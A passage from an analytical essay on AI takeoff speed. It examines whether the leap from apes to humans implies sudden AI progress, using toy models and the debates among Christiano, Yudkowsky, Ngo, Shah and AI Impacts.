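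Christiano goes further and says that individuals barely benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation. That seems too strong, since parents who teach their children help the relatives who count most toward inclusive fitness. But his point holds for most of the knowledge that makes a civilization powerful, because it passes between people who are not close relatives.

### A selector that changes its target

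Suppose, using invented numbers, that evolution or a team of engineers produces 100 units of improvement per period, divided between technology and everything else. Under evolution, technology improves by 1 unit per period for 95 periods, then by 50 units per period for 5 periods.

| Periods | Units to technology, per period | Units to other traits, per period | Technology at the end | All traits at the end |
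|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 95 | 1 | 99 | 95 | 9,500 |
| 96 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 345 | 10,000 |

Technology reaches 345 units, 250 of them in the last five periods. Its growth speeds up fiftyfold even though total improvement stays at 100 units per period and technology becomes no easier to improve. Someone who measured only technology might wrongly conclude that something about it had changed. If the 100 periods stand for the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, the last five cover 350,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*.

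Developers who give technology 50 units per period from the start progress at a constant rate, passing 95 before the end of the second period and 345 before the end of the seventh. They reach these levels much faster than evolution did, and they have a working product at every level along the way. Christiano's reply is compatible with very fast progress in AI, and only removes a reason to expect a sudden change of pace.

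The example assumes that a unit of effort improves technology as much in the first period as in the hundredth. If technology instead could not improve until the other traits had reached 9,000 units, because it needs a good memory, skilled hands and a cooperative social life, evolution's history would look much the same. The early units of effort would do nothing for technology, which would end at about 254 instead of 345, but nearly all of the gain would still come in the last five periods.

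The result is different for developers, though. Even if they want technology from the start, their quickest route is to put all 100 units into the other traits for 90 periods and then switch. Their technology stays at zero until then and passes 345 less than four periods later, so they still see a jump. Evolution's curve has the same shape in both versions, so we can't tell from the curve alone which version is true. Ngo's main doubts about how evolution reached human abilities concern this assumption.

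Christiano's passage contains two explanations. One is that selection shifted toward technology, as in the example. The other is that evolution never selected for technology, and abilities that aren't selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of selection for something else. A shift in selection is a plausible explanation for toolmaking and social learning, which hominins had used for more than two million years. It can't explain science, which is only a few centuries old, far too recent for evolution to have adapted brains to it.

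Science must therefore be a side effect of selection for other abilities. This still supports Christiano's claim that the history of science is weak evidence about a process that aims at scientific ability. But a brain selected for Stone Age problems was good enough for nuclear physics, and Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that some fairly small design changes bring very general abilities.

### Why progress toward a target tends to be smooth

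Christiano's reply depends on a second claim, that progress is usually gradual when people are trying to achieve it. He says that features of human technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimizing them, and that progress in AI's usefulness is "much more likely to be linear" because developers will be optimizing for it.

Christiano distinguished things people have been trying to improve from things they haven't in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours (2018). The number of books in the world once rose abruptly, because books went from an inefficient way of doing something to an efficient one and nobody had been trying to increase their number for its own sake. People have always cared about how fast information travels, so Christiano doesn't expect abrupt changes there, or in how many facts someone who wants to learn facts can learn. He thinks the intelligence and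 economic value of AI are also things people care about.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an assessment from the same period, provides some support from the history of technology. The group measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, it counts a 2007 jump in the playing strength of chess programs as a little over five years of progress. It found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare in measures that people naturally care about, and it had verified about five such jumps at the time. It left out measures that nobody is trying to improve, since these could rise sharply if one rich person took an interest.

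AI Impacts also explains why progress should be smoother when people want the result. Suppose that guns were a hundred times more useful if their bullets traveled just over 500 meters per second instead of just under, and that extra speed otherwise mattered little. Gun makers whose bullets travel at 100 meters per second would know how valuable the faster gun would be, and would spend more and more on it until it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce as an ordinary gun. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price.

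Evolution has no foresight, so it can't build toward a threshold in advance in this way. It can therefore cross one by accident, through small changes, and the whole benefit then comes suddenly.

The gun example is theoretical, and AI Impacts doesn't know how well the facts support it. The group cites nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. The argument also requires gun makers to know that the threshold exists and roughly how to reach it. If nobody had suspected that 500 meters per second was special, nobody would have invested in advance, and the first maker to reach it would have seen a jump in value.

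### How much the human case can show

Christiano thinks that we can't learn much from the human example about whether AI will improve continuously, because evolution lacked the optimization for performance that makes continuous progress likely. He doesn't claim that the example is evidence for a slow takeoff. He expects one for reasons he gives elsewhere in the essay, mainly how other technologies developed.

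Later summaries sometimes make the reply sound stronger. *Changing selection pressures argument*, an entry in the online wiki Issawiki, presents it as an argument for continuous takeoff. That is fair if one already accepts that progress toward a goal is usually continuous. Without that assumption, the reply only removes a piece of evidence for sudden takeoff.

Christiano also argues from parsimony. The contrast between chimpanzees and humans is very unlike the normal pattern of technological development. This could be because intelligence is very unlike other technologies, or because evolution's way of optimizing is very unlike ours. He finds the second explanation simpler because we already know that evolution optimizes differently than we do.

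He then makes this more precise with a remark about probability. Call the hypothesis that minds are prone to jumps *J*, and the leap from apes to humans *L*. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs gives:

odds of *J* after seeing *L* = odds of *J* before × P(*L* given *J*) / P(*L* given not *J*)

The top of the fraction is a probability, so it can't be more than 1. The bottom is the chance of seeing the leap if minds are not prone to jumps. Christiano's story is one way that could happen. If the story has probability *p* when minds are not prone to jumps, and always produces a leap when it is true, the bottom is at least *p*. The leap can therefore multiply the odds of *J* by at most 1/*p*.

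| Probability of the story if minds are not prone to jumps | Largest possible increase in the odds | A 20% belief in jumps rises to at most | A 50% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 22% | 53% |
| 50% | 2 times | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 5 times | 56% | 83% |
| 5% | 20 times | 83% | 95% |

For example, a 20% belief means odds of 1 to 4. If the story has a 50% chance, the leap can at most double those odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the story has only a 5% chance, the odds can rise as high as 20 to 4, or 83%.

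These are upper limits. The real change in belief could be smaller, because evolution might have failed to produce a leap even if minds are prone to jumps. If the chance of a leap in that case was 60%, a story with a 50% chance of being true would let the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the 20% belief would reach 23%. But the limits are too low if the story doesn't guarantee a leap, since selection could shift toward technology and still not produce a species that takes over the planet. If the story, when true, leads to a leap only 40% of the time, a 50% chance that it is true allows a factor of 5 instead of 2, and the 20% belief could reach 56%.

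The limit therefore depends on how likely the story was before anyone took the leap into account, which is hard to judge. Part of the story is nearly certain, since no ape's survival ever depended on doing science. The claims that selection shifted quickly and that technology could have improved at any stage are much less certain. We also can't easily set aside what we know about humans, because most of our ideas about what selection favored come from studying how humans turned out. Yudkowsky says theories that explain away awkward evidence often don't deserve a high prior probability.

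A very low probability also seems hard to defend. Hominin brain growth sped up as hominins came to rely more on tools and on each other, which is what one would expect if selection was changing. For someone who gives the whole story a probability between 20% and 50%, the human case is still evidence for sudden jumps, but it isn't enough to support the argument on its own.

A reader asked Christiano about people of average intelligence, whose brains are about the same size as von Neumann's but who are much worse at inventing technology. Christiano answered that his argument still applies to comparisons between humans but is somewhat weaker, because evolution has come closer to optimizing humans for technical ability than it did with chimpanzees.

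### A useful chimpanzee-level AI

Christiano argued in the interview with 80,000 Hours that if chimpanzees are useless only because nothing selected them for usefulness, an AI with the same resources as a chimpanzee's brain could be very useful. He said that if evolution had been selecting for creatures that could build a civilization, it would have produced worse civilizations earlier instead of going straight to humans. He doubts that monkeys would ever reach space, however long they were left alone, but he mainly blames their social lives, how they imitate one another and how often they forget what one of them has learned, rather than stupidity.

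He uses chess to show how much the target matters. People play it with abilities that evolved for handling objects, planning and dealing with other people, and they play far better than someone who follows a simple chess algorithm with pencil and paper. But a computer running such an algorithm beats every human while using much less computing power than an insect's brain has. Human brains use their enormous capacity very inefficiently at chess because evolution shaped them for other tasks.

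Science probably makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but Christiano thinks nobody knows how much better. He considers it conceivable that a system as intelligent as a crow would outcompete humans at science and engineering if it were designed for that work. He uses a rough ladder of brain sizes that runs from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans, with each step about ten times larger than the last. He thinks AI will transform the world when it reaches human level at the latest, probably at least one step earlier, and plausibly two or three.

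Christiano's 2018 essay makes a similar argument about universality, the ability to keep learning without any fixed limit. If universality is so valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early. It should then arrive in systems that are still weak in other ways, whereas in evolution it arrived in an animal that already had a very sophisticated brain. He therefore argues against picturing early AI as a handicapped human whose handicap gradually shrinks until the AI crosses a threshold and suddenly becomes universal. Christiano suspected that researchers could already have built universal AIs in 2018, but that these would have been too slow to be worth building. He says his case doesn't depend on this. Yudkowsky finds an early arrival very plausible but replies that it doesn't show how long the weak system would stay weak.

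This conclusion doesn't rule out a jump. Christiano said in the interview that if AI makes a jump like the human one, he expects it to come significantly earlier and to produce something significantly less intelligent than a human. The world would then have some time with a transformative but limited AI before anyone built a much stronger one. An earlier jump is not clearly reassuring, though, because transformative AI could arrive with less computing power than the human brain would suggest.

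Even smooth progress could leave little time to react if it were fast enough. Christiano said the argument that makes him most sympathetic to a fast takeoff is about this speed and doesn't depend on a special change near human level. If AI systems gained the equivalent of a doubling in brain size every three months, there might be only a few months between a system that is barely useful and one that gives its owner a decisive advantage. At that rate, the two steps from crow to human on his ladder, a hundredfold increase, would take between six and seven doublings, or about 20 months. Going from a chimpanzee's brain volume to a human's would take less than six months.

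He was not very confident about any of this. He suggested a probability of between a quarter and a third that the first developer of advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and guessed that people who expect a fast takeoff would put it at about two thirds. He thought perhaps one third of those people rely mainly on the leap in the evolutionary record, and the rest have quite different reasons.

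### AI Impacts on "hominid variation"

AI Impacts reached a similar view of the human case. Its assessment covers eleven arguments that AGI is unusually likely to come with a discontinuity. The first, "hominid variation", compares humans with their relatives. The group claims only that evolution's returns jumped somewhere near human level, not that intelligence itself necessarily did.

The main counterargument is Christiano's, but AI Impacts adds a further doubt. Selection favored animals that could prosper physically and socially in the short term. AI Impacts finds it quite unclear that, by this standard, humans improved on earlier hominids disproportionately more than earlier hominids improved on less capable animals.

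Population figures give this some support. Just before farming began, there were a few million humans, around ten times the number of chimpanzees alive today, though humans have since reduced the chimpanzee population. In evolutionary terms, the biological change may therefore have brought a large but not astonishing gain. However, humans by then had a much wider geographical range than chimpanzees, which suggests a larger gain.

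AI Impacts concludes from the counterargument that it should be possible to make humanlike but somewhat less capable agents with chimpanzee-sized brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which made tools and had a brain about that size, comes close to this. The example is imperfect because its ancestors may have had larger brains and passed on abilities that evolved in them, but it makes it harder to believe that a brain of that size is incapable of much technology.

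AI Impacts separately addresses the argument from brain size, including Alexander's version, that running an AI on more hardware might produce a jump. It replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains so cheaply, developers would already be using huge amounts of it by the time they approached AGI. A jump would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for instance because someone had just found an algorithm that made good use of hardware. Evolution's situation was different because food probably limited the size of ape brains.

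The group judged both arguments weak but listed findings that could make them compelling. The first would be that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures that evolution was plausibly selecting for, perhaps indirectly. People's better memory in laboratory tests gives some support for this, but two-year-olds and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks, so the question remains open.

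The second would be that individual ability explains most of human success, rather than the sharing of inventions across a population. The long delay between modern brains and modern technology is evidence against this. The third would be a clear numerical relation between brain size and particular skills. Comparisons between species have not produced one, and the pilot whale's neuron count shows how hard it will be to find one.

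## Would selection for culture have made the human path gradual?

Christiano replies that the human path would have been much less abrupt if selection had favored the abilities behind human power all along. Ngo examines this claim in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by asking whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, and gives a 50% probability that they would. Christiano's reply also makes a claim about AI developers, and Ngo gives a 30% probability that they will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs.

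He asks about culture instead of technology or science because all intellectual work involves absorbing other people's knowledge and building on it. The beginnings of culture in an ape are also much easier to picture than the beginnings of science.

The question was ambiguous, and commenters on the post disagreed about which answer would support Yudkowsky. One thought a "no" would, since it would mean that our ancestors crossed a sharp threshold. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought a "yes" would, because a sudden takeoff needs a simple change that greatly increases ability. He said the answer is obviously yes, since humans did evolve. The only alternative he could see was an extraordinary accident, such as fifty mutations arriving at once when culture needed all fifty.

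Ngo then defined a simple change as one that a fairly short period of medium-strength selection for early forms of culture could produce. He suggested 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations. In that time, only four or five mutations with a 3% advantage could spread one after another, though many more could spread at the same time. If the answer is yes, evolution could easily have produced culture earlier but didn't, so a process that selected for culture could have started early and made steady progress. If the answer is no, culture was out of reach, or not worth having, until much else was in place.

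### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo distinguishes three kinds of skill: general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as recognizing faces and reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good cognitive and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. The comparison of apes with two-year-olds partly supports him. Chimpanzees fell far behind the children on copying, but also behind on reading gaze and intentions, so social skills may be part of what they lack. Ngo also points out that no other animal has anything like a simple language, including parrots, which can easily form words.

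He offers three possible explanations and estimates how likely each is to be the most important one. He calls the numbers very rough.

| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without near-human cognitive and social skills | 40% | An AI's abilities may increase quickly once its other skills are good enough |
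| Selection does not directly favor the skills | 45% | The human jump may be peculiar to evolution, and steady selection for usefulness may bring steady progress |
| The skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% | Developers may be able to add some skills rapidly once an AI has others that they depend on |

Ngo therefore puts 55% on explanations that make a sudden takeoff more likely. His 45% on selection roughly matches his 50% for the question about simple changes, since in both cases evolution could have produced culture earlier.

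Ngo supports the idea that culture was not useful enough by citing Lewis and Laland's finding that skills last much longer when copying becomes slightly more accurate. He also cites Robin Dunbar's view that human brains grew to handle larger social groups, and suggests that culture may be much more useful in a larger group. A reader objected that some skills, such as catching a fish, are easier to teach than others, such as building a house, so the number of skills a species can keep may rise smoothly even if each skill has a sharp threshold. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive but replied that accurate copying matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

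Lewis and Laland's simulations support Ngo on this point, because a group's culture took off only when it gained skills faster than it lost them. But growth is slow when gains only slightly exceed losses. If each step adds or removes one skill, a group that loses skills in 49% of steps gains a net two skills in a hundred steps, while one that loses them in 40% gains twenty. So culture can become worthwhile at a definite point and still take a long time to accumulate many skills.

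The explanation that best fits Christiano's reply is that selection did not directly favor culture. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, but evolution mostly selects among individuals. Speakers may lie, and listeners who get good information may never return the favor. Ngo finds this only partly convincing, because many animals have evolved to help one another despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. The biologist Kevin Laland suggests that language started that way too. It is odd that chimpanzees could evolve to help each other but never evolved early culture, if culture would have been even more useful. Ngo still considers this explanation the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

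He would like to see other cases in which evolution missed an important leap for a long time. Multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion are possible examples. He also considers invasive species, which can multiply suddenly in a new environment, and runaway sexual selection, in which a trait and the preference for it drive each other to extremes. He thinks a change in what selection favors explains both better than a sudden gain in fitness within one environment. They therefore show that traits can change abruptly when selection changes, which is the process Christiano describes, but not that evolution overlooked anything.

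Ngo finds the complexity explanation the hardest to judge. The nested grammar of human language might have required complicated adaptations, or it might reflect ways of thinking that already existed. Human infants learn language very easily. If this ability relied on a long history of selection for general cognitive skills, chimpanzees could not have acquired it quickly.

A single set of credences may hide a difference between cultural skills. Chimpanzees can learn a puzzle-box technique that they fail to invent, so they have some ability to copy, and weak selection is a reasonable explanation for why they copy so poorly. It may be a weaker explanation for their lack of language, because even apes raised by humans, with plenty to learn and people willing to teach them, have not learned to use language as children do.

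### Skills that depend on other skills

If culture depends on other abilities developing first, selecting for it earlier may not help much. In the earlier example, evolution or a team of engineers divides 100 units of improvement per period between technology and other traits. Suppose now that any work on technology is wasted until the other traits reach 4,000 units.

| How the effort is divided | Technology starts to improve | Technology reaches 300 | Technology after 100 periods |
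|---|---|---|---|
| As in evolution: 1 unit to technology for 95 periods, then 50 | period 41 | period 100 | 305 |
| Half to technology and half to other traits throughout | period 81 | period 86 | 1,000 |
| All to other traits until they reach 4,000, then all to technology | period 41 | period 43 | 6,000 |

Constant selection for a trait guarantees steady progress only if the trait can improve from the start. A team that gives technology half its effort from the beginning has a constant target, as Christiano says AI developers do. Its technology still doesn't rise for 80 periods, and then it rises by 50 units per period.

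The long wait also depends on the threshold being all or nothing. Suppose instead that work on technology becomes more productive in proportion to the other traits, reaching half its full productivity when they are at 2,000 units and all of it at 4,000. The team that divides its effort equally would then reach 300 units of technology by period 31 and about 2,000 by period 80, with no long flat stretch. The proportional version seems closer to the truth for copying, because chimpanzees can copy a little. It's harder to say which version is right for grammar.

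The result is different again if technology can improve early but has no value until the other traits are ready, as in Ngo's first explanation. The team that divides its effort equally would have 4,000 units of technology after 80 periods, and all of their value would arrive at once. That jump is larger than the one in the table, but it requires working for 80 periods on something that brings no benefit. Evolution can't do this, and a company that needs to sell products might not either. A team that ignored technology until it was valuable would start from zero, so its rise would be rapid but not instant.

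Developers also benefit from the other traits. If a unit of every trait is equally useful, the total usefulness of the equal-effort team's work in the table grows by 50 units per period before the threshold and 100 afterwards, a noticeable but not revolutionary change. If a unit of technology is a hundred times as useful as a unit of anything else, growth rises from 50 to 5,050 units per period. Whether a threshold matters to the world therefore depends on how much more valuable the delayed ability is than everything developers can sell before reaching it.

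### Shah's objection

Ngo asked whether the human jump came from the odd path evolution took or from the nature of minds, and he read Christiano as attributing it to the path. Shah objected to calling culture an evolutionary oversight because "evolution wasn't trying", which is different from trying and failing. He preferred to avoid such words and say only that evolution did not select for early culture or intelligence, while AI developers will select for them.

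He used his own education as an example. Suppose he studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for research on general relativity. His practice with physics lets him learn algebra much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of his algebra ability would show a sharp jump, while a graph of his physics ability would not. If he had set out to learn algebra first, there would have been no jump. It would be strange to say he had overlooked algebra, since he was trying to learn physics.

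This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a jump in something nobody was aiming at. But the example works only if a beginner can learn algebra gradually without physics. If algebra were impossible without years of physics, he would have seen the same jump even if algebra had been his goal. So Shah's example illustrates one answer to Ngo's question but gives no reason to believe it.

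Ngo replied that culture eventually brings large gains in fitness, so saying that evolution wasn't optimizing for culture is roughly equivalent to saying that it was optimizing badly for fitness. Shah agreed that the second description isn't wrong but thought it was useless for prediction. He said one could equally claim that he had always been optimizing for algebra, since he ended up good at it, although he admitted that this comparison overstated his case.

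Shah asked what Ngo meant by "useful", and whether a monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more children. Ngo meant useful for reproduction, and Shah doubted that early culture was. He agreed that it would help to build a civilization, but evolution doesn't reward an individual for that. Shah may be right, since in the earlier spear example an inventor who taught a band of 50 got back only about 7% of the band's gain.

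Shah also said that he would expect a continuous takeoff even if humans were as poor at optimizing as evolution, as long as they kept evaluating AI systems by their usefulness. This claim is too strong, because in the threshold example the engineers who divided their effort equally never changed their target and still saw a sudden rise. A steady target makes gradual progress more likely, but there also has to be a gradual path to the target.

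### Breeding monkeys for civilization

Ngo proposed a thought experiment that separates the two. Suppose someone breeds monkeys, in each generation choosing those that seem to be making the most progress toward a technological civilization, until the monkeys build one. Would their progress be much smoother than ours was? He starts with monkeys because a lineage that has reached chimpanzees may already be committed to a sharp jump. Ngo leans slightly toward thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expects it to be smoother, at least if the breeder can reward signs of intelligence or culture along the way.

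Shah's condition matters because breeders who reward only civilization would have no basis for choosing among monkeys that, for most of the experiment, would all score zero. Breeders who reward partial progress need measurable differences, and evidence from chimpanzees suggests that these exist. In the experiment with straws and juice, some chimpanzees learned a better technique by watching others.

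The breeders would also have two advantages over evolution. They could select whole groups that keep and share skills well, so a teacher's full contribution to the group would count toward selection. They could also teach each group skills it had not invented, so good learners would be valuable from the first generation, whereas hominins had to build up a stock of skills first.

These advantages make it likely that copying would improve fairly smoothly, but it is less clear that civilization would follow in the same way. Thousands of years of breeding have made dogs good at reading people without bringing them any closer to technology. The monkeys could likewise keep improving on whatever the breeders measured without getting closer to civilization. The experiment therefore supports Christiano's side on copying, but leaves open whether language and abstract thought would also improve gradually.

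### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about why chimpanzees are nearly useless. Christiano argues that nothing optimized them to be useful. Yudkowsky argues that they are not general, an answer that doesn't depend on what breeders could do. He gave it in his September 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, and MIRI (2021) published the log that November.

Building the first nuclear plant required nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors had to deal with, so evolution was never going to select for each of these separately. Human brains evolved to chip hand axes, make water pouches and outwit other humans, and they turned out to be general enough for all of these fields. People still had to invent new ways of thinking, but these did not need new brains, so they could spread much faster than genetic changes.

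Yudkowsky concludes that something in the space of possible designs lets a small change produce "a lump of capability". Natural selection adds genes, and not too many of them. Every gene in the chimpanzee-like ancestor had done well at the tasks of an ape's life. If humans gained so many abilities at once, then there must be a way to give them to an ape by adding relatively few genes, whatever evolution was selecting for.

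He makes this point when he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact. He adds that no chimpanzee spaceship gets 10% of the way to the Moon. In his view, evolution did not first find something that generalized 95% as well as humans and had 10% of the impact, because the underlying technology of minds does not work that way.

The 95% is not a measurement, and it is little evidence of how hard the last 5% was to find. The 10% depends on what one counts and when. Measured by population, today's chimpanzees have roughly a tenth of the impact that humans had just before farming. Humans already had modern brains by then, and the enormous gap in output appeared later.

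Christiano says that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky replies that before evolution could produce a human, it produced *Homo erectus*, a slightly worse human. He means that a precursor can exist without having a comparable impact. He is right if impact is measured by output, but if it is measured by geographical range, *Homo erectus* already had a large share of later human success.

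Yudkowsky concedes to Christiano that we should expect the curve of generality to look at least somewhat different if people are optimizing for it, because neither humans nor chimpanzees were selected for generality. In his account, humans "just wandered into" a part of the design space that happened to be general enough.

His examples are GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could handle a wide range of problems expressed as text, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari video games and played many of the Atari games better than a chimpanzee could. He considers both less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee. But he says they are more general than an animal at a similar stage of cognitive evolution would be, because training let them absorb many shallow patterns from large datasets.

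But he doesn't think this concession is enough to establish Christiano's slow takeoff. Developers might build useful, shallow systems, and these might last for a few years, but the deeper kind of generality would still be there to find. He also thinks an AI that becomes general early might have abilities our ancestors lacked when they started thinking deeply, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic or reading its own memory. It would then be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain in some ways and much more capable in others.

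Yudkowsky's broader complaint is that Christiano's reply is an argument from ignorance. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to work out what hominin evolution implied about the relation between investment and results. He says Christiano only notes that the circumstances will be different and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth. This is partly fair, because different circumstances don't by themselves make progress smooth. But Christiano also cites evidence for smooth progress from the history of technology, and Yudkowsky's own conclusion has a similar gap.

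The human example supports the claim that a small addition to an ape's brain can bring very general abilities, a possibility Christiano accepts. Some small addition to an AI might therefore do the same, though engineers might not find it easily. The example doesn't show that there are no valuable halfway versions. Evolution didn't select for what an engineer would value, so its failure to produce such versions is weak evidence that they can't be built. But this difference in selection doesn't show that such versions exist.

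### When a new process overtakes an old one

In the conversation that followed, Christiano said he expects AI to overtake humans gradually. In any given field, AI systems will become more useful until their output is comparable to that of humans. Growth will then speed up somewhat, because total output is the sum of what humans and AI produce, and the AI part grows faster. One can estimate how long takeoff will last from the time AI takes to double its impact, which he expects to be about a year rather than weeks.

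He applies this to AI research, arguing that an AI that does research alone will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. He asks why it would overtake them only once it can double its abilities in 10 seconds, since it should first pass through a stage where doubling takes a year. He compares Yudkowsky's view to predicting that cultural evolution will be infinitely fast, when the more obvious prediction is that it will overtake genetic evolution once the two are equally fast.

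In Christiano's scenario, AI still overtakes humans quickly. He imagines AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. The first doubling would serve as a warning, but if this pattern continued, people would have only about a year to respond.

Yudkowsky replied by asking when in hominin history intelligence was as fast as evolution, meaning that "as fast as" has no clear meaning here. He made the same objection about AI research. He had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, but he could not say what would be on the vertical axis of a graph of that progress. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much the quality of the results improves when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first would be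 interesting to measure but saw no obvious connection to anything important.

Hominin culture probably began to change about as fast as genes at some point before or during the period from 90,000 to 35,000 years ago. On the earlier figures, even a strongly favored mutation needs about 22,000 years to spread, so genetic evolution usually takes at least tens of thousands of years to change a large population much. Hand axes hardly changed for a million years, so culture was probably no faster at that time. The new tools and ornaments of 90,000 to 35,000 years ago appeared at a pace at least comparable to that of genetic evolution. Humans then took tens of thousands more years to develop farming and almost another 12,000 to develop industry.

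This supports Christiano's claim that a faster process overtakes a slower one without first becoming enormously fast. It also shows that how sudden a transition looks depends heavily on the timescale used to measure it. Yudkowsky notes that humans took only 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI. Since 10,000 years is almost nothing in evolutionary time, he translates this into a month between an AI that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is great at it. But 10,000 years is short only compared with genetic evolution. In AI, the slower process is human research, which already moves at the speed of cultural change. If the new process overtakes human research when the two are equally fast, the transition should start at a pace that researchers can follow.

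Yudkowsky's other reply is that feedback can make a small difference matter enormously. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if the multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001. This is true, but when the factor is just above 1, the reaction grows slowly. Operators who pull the control rod out gradually see slow growth before fast growth, and they miss the slow stage only if they pull the rod out a long way at once. The equivalent for AI would be a new method that developers immediately run on far more computing power than it needs to sustain its own improvement.

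Christiano accepts one such case. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people are at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. His argument about equal speeds therefore applies only if people use each AI for research as soon as it is good enough to help.

### Humans and cheetahs

In a second log, from 4 November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss how human evolution would have gone with a better selector. Yudkowsky says that, on the surface, human evolution looks as if one corporation won the whole race with no competitors. Christiano agrees that the winner took so much that the outcome looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. But he says there were competitors, tens of millions of years behind, which was a reasonable gap on evolution's timescale. He also says corporations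 can pool money and workers on a scale that species can't, so the comparison doesn't persuade him about how concentrated power will be.

Yudkowsky then supposes that brains produce a quantity he calls G, and that an animal needs a lot of it before it can outdo specialists. Even a thousand years ago, humans could not travel faster than cheetahs. If an investor had been in charge of the cheetahs instead of natural selection, that investor could have copied competitors and put money into anything with easily predictable returns. The investor would have spent money on muscles and tendons, and perhaps wanted to match falcons, but would not have copied humans until very late. So even a selector with ordinary business sense might overlook general intelligence, because small amounts of it don't make an animal faster.

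Christiano replies that the comparison leaves out the most important use of AI. In the analogy, a faster cheetah corresponds to a better robot, and natural selection corresponds to the people who design robots. He cares less about when an AGI becomes a better robot than about when it can replace the designers. Nothing in the evolutionary story corresponds to this, because no early hominin could help natural selection design animals. He expects the line of AI that leads to AGI to be mediocre before it is great, and a mediocre version to be extremely valuable for research and development, especially for developing AI. He therefore expects this line to attract huge investment years before any AI could take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks that if AI could replace humans at designing better robots, the world would be about to end or would already have ended.

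The cheetah argument shows that paying attention to returns isn't the same as selecting for culture, because the result depends on which returns the investor wants. But it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2013 inference from the brain's energy budget, that as hominin brains grew, the fitness gains from better thinking kept outweighing the extra energy used. Small amounts of G were therefore already valuable to the hominins that had them, and unimpressive only to someone who cared about running speed. The comparison with AI then depends on whether customers of early general systems are more like the cheetah investor, who has one narrow need that a specialist meets better, or more like a hominin, which benefits from being somewhat better at many tasks.

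Christiano also doubts that brains give an advantage only so late. He thinks a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an ordinary elephant without using tools, after some practice or a short period of evolution to adapt the brain to the new body. He thinks human brains are better than other animals' brains at movement, navigation and planning motion, and that a brain that can do research is similar to one that can control a body very well. If so, work on ordinary robots and work on AGI are closely related, and progress in one should help with the other. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was the crux of their disagreement. He thinks humans without tools could not wipe out the large animals of a continent, because brains give an advantage only with enough general intelligence to build weapons.

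Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about animals. Christiano said he could change his mind if he learned that humans are not especially good at motor control. That would make the world look more like Yudkowsky's, he said, but would not by itself persuade him of a fast takeoff. Comparing how well different species plan and control their movements would therefore bear on the dispute more directly than further argument about spaceships.

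The next day, Yudkowsky summarized his model as a machine that starts working when enough pieces come together, rather than a dial that makes everything happen 50% faster when turned up by 50%. This is close to the example in which technology waits for other traits. He allows that such an AI might start slowly by his standards, with humans having to push it along until its gains begin to accumulate quickly. His model therefore also has a stage in which AI is improving but still depends on people, and the two disagree about how long that stage would last and how much the AI would be worth during it. For hominins, the corresponding stage, between the first accumulated skills and rapid cultural growth, lasted anywhere from tens of thousands of years to more than a million, depending on when culture became cumulative.

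## Will AI developers overlook what evolution overlooked?

Christiano's reply also assumes that AI developers, who try to make AI useful from the start, won't neglect anything as valuable as culture was to our ancestors. Ngo's second question in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is about this assumption: "Will humans continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to our AIs?" He puts the probability of a yes at 30%.

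Developers would fail to pursue all simple and powerful ideas if they ignored even one for a few years, but most such lapses would do little damage to Christiano's case. A sudden jump requires developers to overlook for a long time an idea that makes a large difference on its own.

### Ideas that a whole field misses

Ngo's main example is the history of neural networks. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of the simple networks of the time, and mainstream researchers dismissed the approach for years. Neural networks now underlie almost every leading AI system. Ngo says other sciences have missed ideas of similar importance, either because nobody thought of them or because mainstream academics rejected them.

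He also suspects that scientists who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that chimpanzees could gain enormously from it. AI developers know from the example of humans which abilities to aim for. But the example doesn't lead them straight to the ideas that produce those abilities, because people still understand little about how human intelligence works.

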